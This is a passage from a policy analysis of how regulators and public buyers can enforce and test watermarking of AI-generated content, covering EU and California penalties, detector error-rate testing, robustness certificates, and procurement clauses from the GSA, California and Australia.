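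Withdrawal has by far the largest effect, but authorities will rarely use it because it also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. Nasz Dziennik reports that the Polish commission can order a withdrawal if a system poses a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. A voice-cloning service that fraudsters use every day might meet that test, but an app that makes unmarked birthday cards would not.

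The example also leaves out bad publicity, business customers who need marked output, and exclusion from public contracts. If these losses are large, the maximum fine need not exceed the whole gain to deter a breach. The €100 million would also shrink if rivals marked their output too, as in the earlier game with two providers, because unhappy customers would have fewer alternatives. But authorities often impose less than the maximum, so the calculation may also overstate how well the EU's fines deter breaches.

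California's penalty would hardly matter to this provider. If each day counts as one violation, a year without marks would cost it about $1.8 million. But a student who publishes an image model could owe $150,000 after a single month. A penalty linked to turnover, with a modest minimum for companies that have none, would suit both cases better.

### How a regulator could prove a breach

A breach is easiest to prove when an image generator adds no mark. An inspector can make a hundred pictures, read their metadata and run the provider's detector on them. If neither check finds a mark and the provider can't show another way to detect one, the provider has few arguments left, and the AI Act's feasibility clause hardly helps it.

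A provider accused of using a weak text watermark can reply that nothing better is technically feasible. The regulator then has to establish how well the watermark works and what other methods could achieve. It should start by collecting outputs through ordinary accounts, without announcing the test, so that the provider can't give it special treatment. The sample should cover several languages, subjects and lengths, with a log proving where each text came from. The regulator should also edit copies in fixed ways, such as replacing 10% of the words.

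Next, the regulator runs the detector on these texts and on texts that people wrote without AI, and compares the results with the provider's stated error rates. Suppose the provider claims to detect 95% of unedited 400-token passages, and the detector finds 17 out of 20. A detector with a true rate of 95% would find 17 or fewer about 8% of the time, so the result could be due to chance. If the detector finds 170 out of 200, the share is the same, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

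Testing for false positives requires a larger sample. If a provider claims a rate of at most 0.1%, the regulator has to test about 3,000 unmarked texts and get no false alarms to confirm it with 95% confidence. A small national authority could hardly do this separately for every provider and language, so it makes sense for authorities to share test collections.

An inspector would have to look inside the company to see how many keys it uses, whether some customers get unmarked output, and which threshold the detector applies. The provider may also switch the watermark off where the next word is highly predictable. Nemecek and colleagues point out that providers have good reason to do this, since watermarking such text achieves little, but that none discloses whether it does or how much of its output is affected. An inspector who knows only that short, factual answers lack a mark can't tell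 whether the provider leaves out the watermark just for predictable text or whether much more of its output is unmarked.

Finally, the regulator has to show that the provider could have done better at a reasonable cost. A rival's higher detection rate is relevant but not conclusive, because a model that writes more predictable text leaves less room for a watermark. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, the detector returned "inconclusive" for 5% of the less predictable text and 52% of the more predictable text, though both had the same length and amount of editing. A fair test would therefore run a published method on the provider's own model and compare the two watermarks. If the published method works much better and costs little more, the provider's argument about feasibility fails.

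### What outsiders cannot verify

The public can do almost none of the work needed to prove a breach. Nemecek and colleagues argue that text watermarking fails mainly in governance, because nobody outside a company can check what it says about the watermark it uses. They sort the claims in the dispute over Claude by what is needed to settle them. Researchers can test some claims on open models with public tools, while others require access that only the company can give. Claims about keys require an independent auditor, and none exists at present.

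Anthropic's assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens was the only one that could be tested on Claude itself. Outside checks have so far been consistent with it, which is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, but they don't show who holds the keys.

Nemecek and colleagues derive five requirements from these gaps:

1. **Matched outputs.** The provider releases texts from the same model with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of just yes or no.
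2. **Disclosure of settings.** It publishes the type and strength of the watermark, any cut-off for predictable text, and the share of output below that cut-off.
3. **Accredited audits.** An independent body inspects how the company manages its keys. The company also publishes its detector's error rates and offers a way to dispute a result that it does not control alone.
4. **A shared test protocol.** Everyone measures the same things at the same text lengths and false-positive rates, with separate results for each language and type of content.
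5. **Interoperable detection.** People can submit a text once and get a scored answer from every provider's detector.

A company could easily meet the first two on its own, since producing matched texts takes little more than changing a setting. Nemecek and colleagues also argue that publishing the settings would not make the watermark easier to remove, because the attacks that work, such as paraphrasing, don't use them. The last three need an auditor, a protocol and a forum that no single company can provide.

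The argument is persuasive about users and journalists but weaker about regulators, who can demand information that the public can't. Nemecek and colleagues also go slightly too far when they write that the code of practice specifies none of what is missing. The code requires documented tests and signed detection results, and sets a date for interoperable watermark detection. But it sets no common test protocol or minimum detection rate, so a regulator with full access could still disagree with the provider about which test to rely on.

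### A certificate that a regulator can test

Delbianco and colleagues propose making the feasibility clause testable by having the provider prepare a robustness certificate from independent test data before launch. The certificate would list the versions of the model, watermark and detector, and the languages, text lengths and levels of predictability tested. For each kind of editing, it would give the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the share of inconclusive results. It would also have to report failures and the kinds of text for which the detector doesn't work. The keys would stay secret, but an independent assessor could see confidential details.

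The certificate would have no official status in EU product law, but it would be useful because it replaces a vague promise with a claim that somebody can disprove. If a provider certifies 90% detection for English news articles of 1,000 tokens with 5% of the words changed, an inspector can test whether the detector reaches that rate on such articles.

The second part of the proposal is a signed report for each checked text. The detector compares the text's score with those of two calibration sets, one of marked texts and one of unmarked texts. Suppose each set has 999 texts, and only four of the unmarked ones score at least as high as the checked text. The detector computes (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. If the provider allows 1% false attributions, the detector rules out "unmarked". Suppose also that 300 of the marked texts score no higher than the checked text. The corresponding figure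 is (300 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 30.1%. This is above a 10% limit for wrongly excluding marked texts, so "marked" remains possible. The report then states that the evidence supports a mark.

If 40 unmarked texts had scored at least as high, the first figure would have been 4.1%. The provider could then rule out neither explanation, and the result would be "inconclusive". If the score is unusual for both sets, the result is also "inconclusive", but the provider should check whether something has changed, such as the model's version. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unmarked texts in the relevant category, so a provider can't honestly offer it for a language in which it has tested only 50 such texts.

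Besides the result, the report would contain a hash of the text, the versions and calibration set used, the score, and whether the text falls within the conditions the certificate covers. The provider would sign the report so that a student or a court could show it to another expert. Delbianco and colleagues insist that the report must never give a "probability that AI wrote this". The statistical result also does not decide who has to prove what in a legal dispute.

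The third part is recalibration, in which the provider would monitor scores, complaints and common kinds of editing, and issue a new version of the certificate after any significant change to the model or detector. In the simulation, recalibration led the detector to give inconclusive results instead of wrong ones. With calibration sets that matched the editing, it recognised 88% of marked 1,600-token texts when they were unedited, but only 3% when 40% of the tokens had changed. Nearly all the rest became inconclusive. It never wrongly attributed more than 1.7% of the unmarked texts.

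Nobody has shown that the proposal works on a commercial chatbot, and its guarantees hold only if the disputed text resembles the calibration texts. It also has a weakness as an enforcement tool, because a provider that promises very little can easily keep its promise. A regulator would have to combine the certificate with a minimum standard, or at least compare it with what a published method achieves on the same model.

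### Compliance on paper

A provider could technically comply with the duty by using marks that hardly anyone can check. It might watermark every long answer, but so weakly that the detector finds only a third of them after light editing, and give the detector only to a few approved experts. Nemecek and colleagues warn that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual" in this way. This can happen without bad faith, because a company that pays for marking but gains little from good detection will tend to stop improving its watermarks once its lawyers are satisfied that it complies.

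The code may make this worse by letting companies restrict access to text detectors while results are unreliable. Delbianco and colleagues note that reliability depends partly on how much a provider spends on development and testing, so a company that would rather keep its detector private has a reason not to improve it. Authorities could limit the incentive by giving independent researchers access from the start and reviewing the restriction at fixed dates.

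Publishing comparable results for every provider may be the easiest remedy, because it doesn't require proof of a breach. A newspaper could report that one chatbot's text is detectable 80% of the time and another's 30%, and the second chatbot's provider would have to explain why.

### Does signing the code soften enforcement?

According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. This makes enforcement more lenient in one respect, because signatories that carry out the code's measures can expect few questions about whether they should have chosen a better method.

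But signing also gives inspectors specific commitments to check. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that a signatory's image files carry a watermark but no signed metadata, or that the signatory offers no free image detector. A company that has not signed the code, such as Midjourney, could respond to the same findings by arguing that its own method works equally well.

An authority can fine a signatory only for breaking the AI Act itself, not the code, and the company may still try to show that it complied with the Act by other means. But it would find it awkward to argue that the code's measures were not feasible after publicly accepting that they were.

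Signing the code makes it easier to prove that a provider's marks or detectors are missing. But it may protect a provider whose text watermark performs poorly, because the code sets no minimum detection rate.

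## Public procurement as a way to require marking

A public body that buys an AI system, such as a state tourist board that wants an image generator, can make marking a condition of the contract even where no general law requires it of the seller. The buyer can refuse to pay until the provider shows that its marks work, whereas a regulator has to prove that the provider broke the law. Companies that dislike the condition can decline to bid, so it binds only firms that want the sale, and it normally covers only what they deliver under the contract.

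### A marking clause, step by step

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for buying AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has no term on marking AI output, but several of its terms would work in a marking clause.

To be eligible, each bidder has to show that it already marks its images and has a working detector. Signing the EU code could count as evidence, but the board should accept other proof, since capable companies such as Adobe have not signed the section for providers. Many bidders will resell another company's model, and the 2025 audit found that watermarks often disappear when this happens. The GSA draft makes the contractor responsible for any outside company whose AI it uses, and the board could likewise make the contractor responsible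 for marking.

The technical specification then requires signed metadata and a watermark on every image, both switched on by default, whether staff use the website or a programming interface. It should describe performance rather than name a product, because otherwise only Google and its partners could bid. The GSA draft also bars proprietary formats that need extra licences or tie the government to one vendor. A similar term for marks would let the board check its old pictures after changing supplier.

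The board needs a pass mark for its acceptance test and could borrow the one that *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes for audits under the AI Act. The detector must find at least 70% of marked items after six standard alterations, and wrongly flag no more than one unmarked item in 10,000. Google allowed ten times as many false positives when it reported a 98% detection rate for its image watermark after severe alterations, so the 70% threshold is less lenient than it looks. If the board set a much higher pass mark, it might have only one bidder.

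The strict limit on false positives helps the board more than a few extra percentage points of detection would. The detection rate divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a positive result indicates a mark. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the ratio is 7,000. If 1% of the images that the board checks are marked, an image that tests positive has a 98.6% chance of being marked. With a detector that finds 99% of marked images but wrongly flags 1% of the others, the ratio is 99 and the chance is 50%.

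An agency can check a watermark detector's detection rate with a small sample. If the detector finds the mark in 152 of 200 altered images, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above 70%. Confirming a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 unmarked images with no false alarms, so a central purchasing body should run that test once on behalf of all agencies.

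The contract also has to keep the marks working when the software changes. The GSA draft asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government at least 30 days with a new major version before they withdraw the old one. It also requires notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or performance. But a vendor wouldn't have to report a watermark failure it hasn't noticed. Even if the vendor notices right away, a board that makes 40 pictures a day could publish 280 unmarked ones before the notice arrives. A marking clause should therefore name the loss of a mark as a change the vendor must report, and let the board repeat a small test every month.

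Finally, the clause needs remedies. The board can withhold payment until the system passes and require the vendor to replace any unmarked files at no charge. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the GSA's June draft added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract for cause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version lets the government suspend use at any time. It also caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 in the tourist board's case. On a small order, the vendor probably cares more about losing the customer than about the money.

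### What US federal rules require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set out steps that could have led to a federal purchasing rule, but no rule resulted. Section 4.5 required the Commerce Department to report on methods for authenticating and labelling content and then to write guidance. The White House budget office would next tell agencies how to label and authenticate the digital content they published. The council that writes the government's general purchasing rules would consider amending them to take account of the guidance only after that. In a separate memo in March 2024, the budget office encouraged, but did not require, agencies to buy generative AI that could label its output, where feasible.

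President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the budget office's guidance on government content was due in June. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva consider NIST AI 100-4, a technical report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main federal reference left. The report is guidance, so a vendor has to follow it only if a contract requires it.

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says it applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that handles government data. The March draft contains no duty to mark output, and its only use of the word "labeling" concerns keeping the government's data separate from other customers'. Neither Will nor Wiley reports a marking duty in the final version, which covers data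 protection, subcontractors, factual accuracy and notice of changes.

This clause would not be an ideal place for a marking term. The clause covers products built around language models, so the term would mainly affect text, where watermarks perform worst, and it might not cover a stand-alone image generator.

The March draft touched on marking indirectly. It would have required contractors to disclose whether they had configured their systems to comply with a regulatory framework from outside the US federal government. Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic added because of EU law, would arguably have had to be disclosed. This requirement would not have banned such features, but it suggests that federal buyers might be wary of features added to satisfy a foreign regulator.

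### California, the EU and Australia

California comes closer to requiring marking through procurement, but does not do so. State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March, describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. Under the order, two departments are to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts, but these cover illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, not marking.

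A different part of the order directs the Department of Technology to advise agencies on how to watermark AI-generated or significantly manipulated images and video. The Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) calls this the first of its kind in the country. The advice was due by 28 July 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has published it. It was supposed to follow the state's marking law at the time, State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, which required providers to offer users a visible label. The legislature removed that requirement in September, so any advice from July would already need revising.

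The order is weaker than some commentary suggested. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. Only recommendations were due on 28 July, although Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* said that the standards would begin "gating access" to the state's economy that day.

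A purchasing rule would add less in California than elsewhere, because the state's marking law already covers the image generators that an agency would ordinarily buy. A contract could still require marking for text and for systems that only an agency's own staff can use, neither of which the law covers.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but a buyer's contract can add what the Act leaves open, such as a minimum detection rate and a test date. The EU's model clauses for buying AI, revised in 2025, are voluntary. They are based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and not on its marking duty, so a city that wants a tested watermark has to write that term itself.

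Australia has a firmer rule, but it applies to government agencies rather than the companies that sell them AI tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 8* requires agencies to apply visible watermarks and metadata to AI-generated media that may directly affect a user. A logo for an internal team, for example, needs neither. The statement only recommends hidden watermarks. An agency could comply by adding the marks after its AI tool has made the media, but buying a tool that adds metadata automatically would be easier, so the rule creates some demand for marking.

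| Rule | Must sellers mark AI output? | Must agencies mark what they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal: GSA clause | No marking term reported | Not covered |
| California: Executive Order N-5-26 | No | The order calls for advice, on images and video only |
| EU: model clauses | No, but the AI Act requires it | Not covered; the AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes and some text |
| Australia: Statement 8 | No | Yes, with visible watermarks and metadata, if the media may directly affect a user |

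Individual departments sometimes go further. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual* requires a disclosure on any content that generative AI has created or substantially altered and that staff use to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits. The requirement covers text, which the state's marking law leaves out. But the department is responsible for the disclosure, and the manual's wording does not require a machine-readable mark.

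### Signing what a government publishes

Most of these rules cover what an agency does with its own content rather than whether the AI it buys marks its output. An AI mark indicates that a machine made a picture, while an agency's signature shows that the agency issued it, however it was made.

Suppose a forger uses a model that doesn't mark its output to make a video of a governor ordering an evacuation. A marking requirement in the state's AI contracts would not prevent this, because the forger did not use the state's tools. If the state signs all its genuine emergency videos, a newsroom can check the forged file and find that it has no signature. This check is useful only if the state signs consistently and newsrooms can get the original file, because genuine videos can also lose their signatures.

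A flood map that an agency makes with AI should carry both an AI mark and the agency's signature, so that readers know it is synthetic and official. With only the AI mark, a cautious platform might treat a real warning as a suspected fake.

Biden's order mainly concerned signing and labelling of this kind, and the stated purpose of this part was to strengthen public confidence in official government content. California has had a related provision for some time. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, state law refers to developing or identifying ways for creators to certify original media cryptographically and for the public to check that certification without giving up much privacy.

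Signing doesn't depend on AI companies, so a government can start at any time, but it has to protect its private keys. The threat model by Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva includes an attacker who compromises a C2PA signing key with a budget under $50,000. A fake evacuation order with a valid state signature would be far more dangerous than an unsigned one, so an agency also needs a quick way to revoke a stolen key.

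### Does government buying spread a standard?

Supporters of using procurement this way hope that private buyers will follow the government's example. If it affected only the government's own purchases, it would be a minor addition to the law. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studies the best measured case, which comes from green buildings. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme. The rules did not bind private developers, and Simcoe and Toffel asked whether developers in those cities nevertheless registered more buildings for LEED.

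Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them with all other cities would be misleading. The study used data on 735 cities and matched adopters with non-adopters that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents care about the environment. This left 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities. The four largest cities had no suitable match and were excluded.

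Private developers registered about 2.1 more LEED buildings a year in the adopting cities, an increase of about 30%. The policies added only about 0.56 public buildings a year, so there were almost four extra private buildings for each extra public one. The effect also extended to 80 neighboring cities without a policy, where private registrations were about 12% higher than in their own comparison group.

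The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel track the same cities before and after adoption. The estimate for adopters is still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for neighbours is significant. This may be because there are only 26 adopters, but it leaves some doubt about how much of the 30% the policies caused.

The likely explanation, which matters more for AI than the exact figure, is that developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, while those professionals were waiting for clients who wanted it. City projects gave the architects and contractors a guaranteed first customer. The number of accredited professionals rose by 22% in adopting cities, although that result is only weakly significant. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the policies worked mainly by raising awareness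 of LEED.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys little, adopters gain few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature. The first condition probably applies to AI marking, because government is unlikely to approach the share of spending in consumer image and chatbot services that it had in US maintenance and repair construction, which was 26%. The second also applies, because a provider can't usually charge a consumer more for a watermarked picture, whereas certified buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent. The third does not apply, at least for text, because text watermarks are far from mature.

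Editing software that preserves signed metadata, archives that store it, and services that read several companies' watermarks may match the architects more closely than the generators do. Few newsrooms will pay for such tools while most files arrive without marks, and developers have little reason to improve them without customers. A government that required them for its own press offices would be a dependable first customer. Simcoe and Toffel cite a similar effect, in which government purchases of cars that run on both petrol and ethanol led local filling stations to supply more ethanol. Procurement therefore seems more likely to spread tools that read and preserve marks than to persuade reluctant providers to add them.

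They also describe how a purchasing rule can backfire. If there is a sharp pass mark, suppliers may aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. If every public contract required 70% detection, a company whose watermark is detected 90% of the time might see no reason to maintain that rate. Awarding extra points for higher detection rates would reduce that risk.

### Speed, legal risk and reach

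Procurement can impose requirements faster than legislation. GSA took about seven months to get from its March draft to a clause in force, including two rounds of public comment. The first duties under California's marking statute took effect about two years after passage, as did the AI Act's marking duty. Purchasing rules can also be withdrawn quickly, although Bloomberg Government calls California's approach "harder to unwind than policy". One presidential signature ended Biden's order, and Will notes that GSA can rescind its clause until it completes a formal rulemaking.

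A purchasing rule also carries less constitutional risk in the United States. A state that orders marked pictures is choosing what to buy, much as it might specify the paper for its brochures, so a compelled-speech claim would be weak. The risk grows if the contract also makes the vendor mark output for all its other customers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of receiving funds. A vendor could bring a similar challenge, although a factual mark is much less objectionable than a compulsory opinion. Federal pre-emption is also less of a threat. According to an article reposted on longform.social, President Trump's December 2025 order exempted state procurement from its campaign against state AI laws.

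Contracts could also produce the performance data that the public lacks. If a central purchasing body ran the same test on every bidder and published the results, schools, newspapers and foreign regulators could use them. The GSA draft, by contrast, gives the government the right to run its own automated tests on a vendor's system but treats the tests and methods as government data that it need not disclose. A marking clause should require publication of the detection and false-positive rates but keep the test files secret so that vendors can't tune their systems to the test.

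The main weakness of a procurement requirement is that it may not affect what providers sell to other customers. Suppose a provider earns $1 billion a year, including $20 million from public contracts. If marking all its output drove away 3% of its other business, it would lose $29.4 million, more than it earns from those contracts. It would do better to mark only a separate government version. For text, such a version need not cost much, since OpenAI already lets developers outside the EU turn on its watermark in their own products. Most large providers already mark all their images, so for images a contract would mainly improve the testing.

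Procurement requirements have even less influence over the tools that do the most harm, such as apps that undress people in photographs, because their operators do not plan to bid for government contracts.
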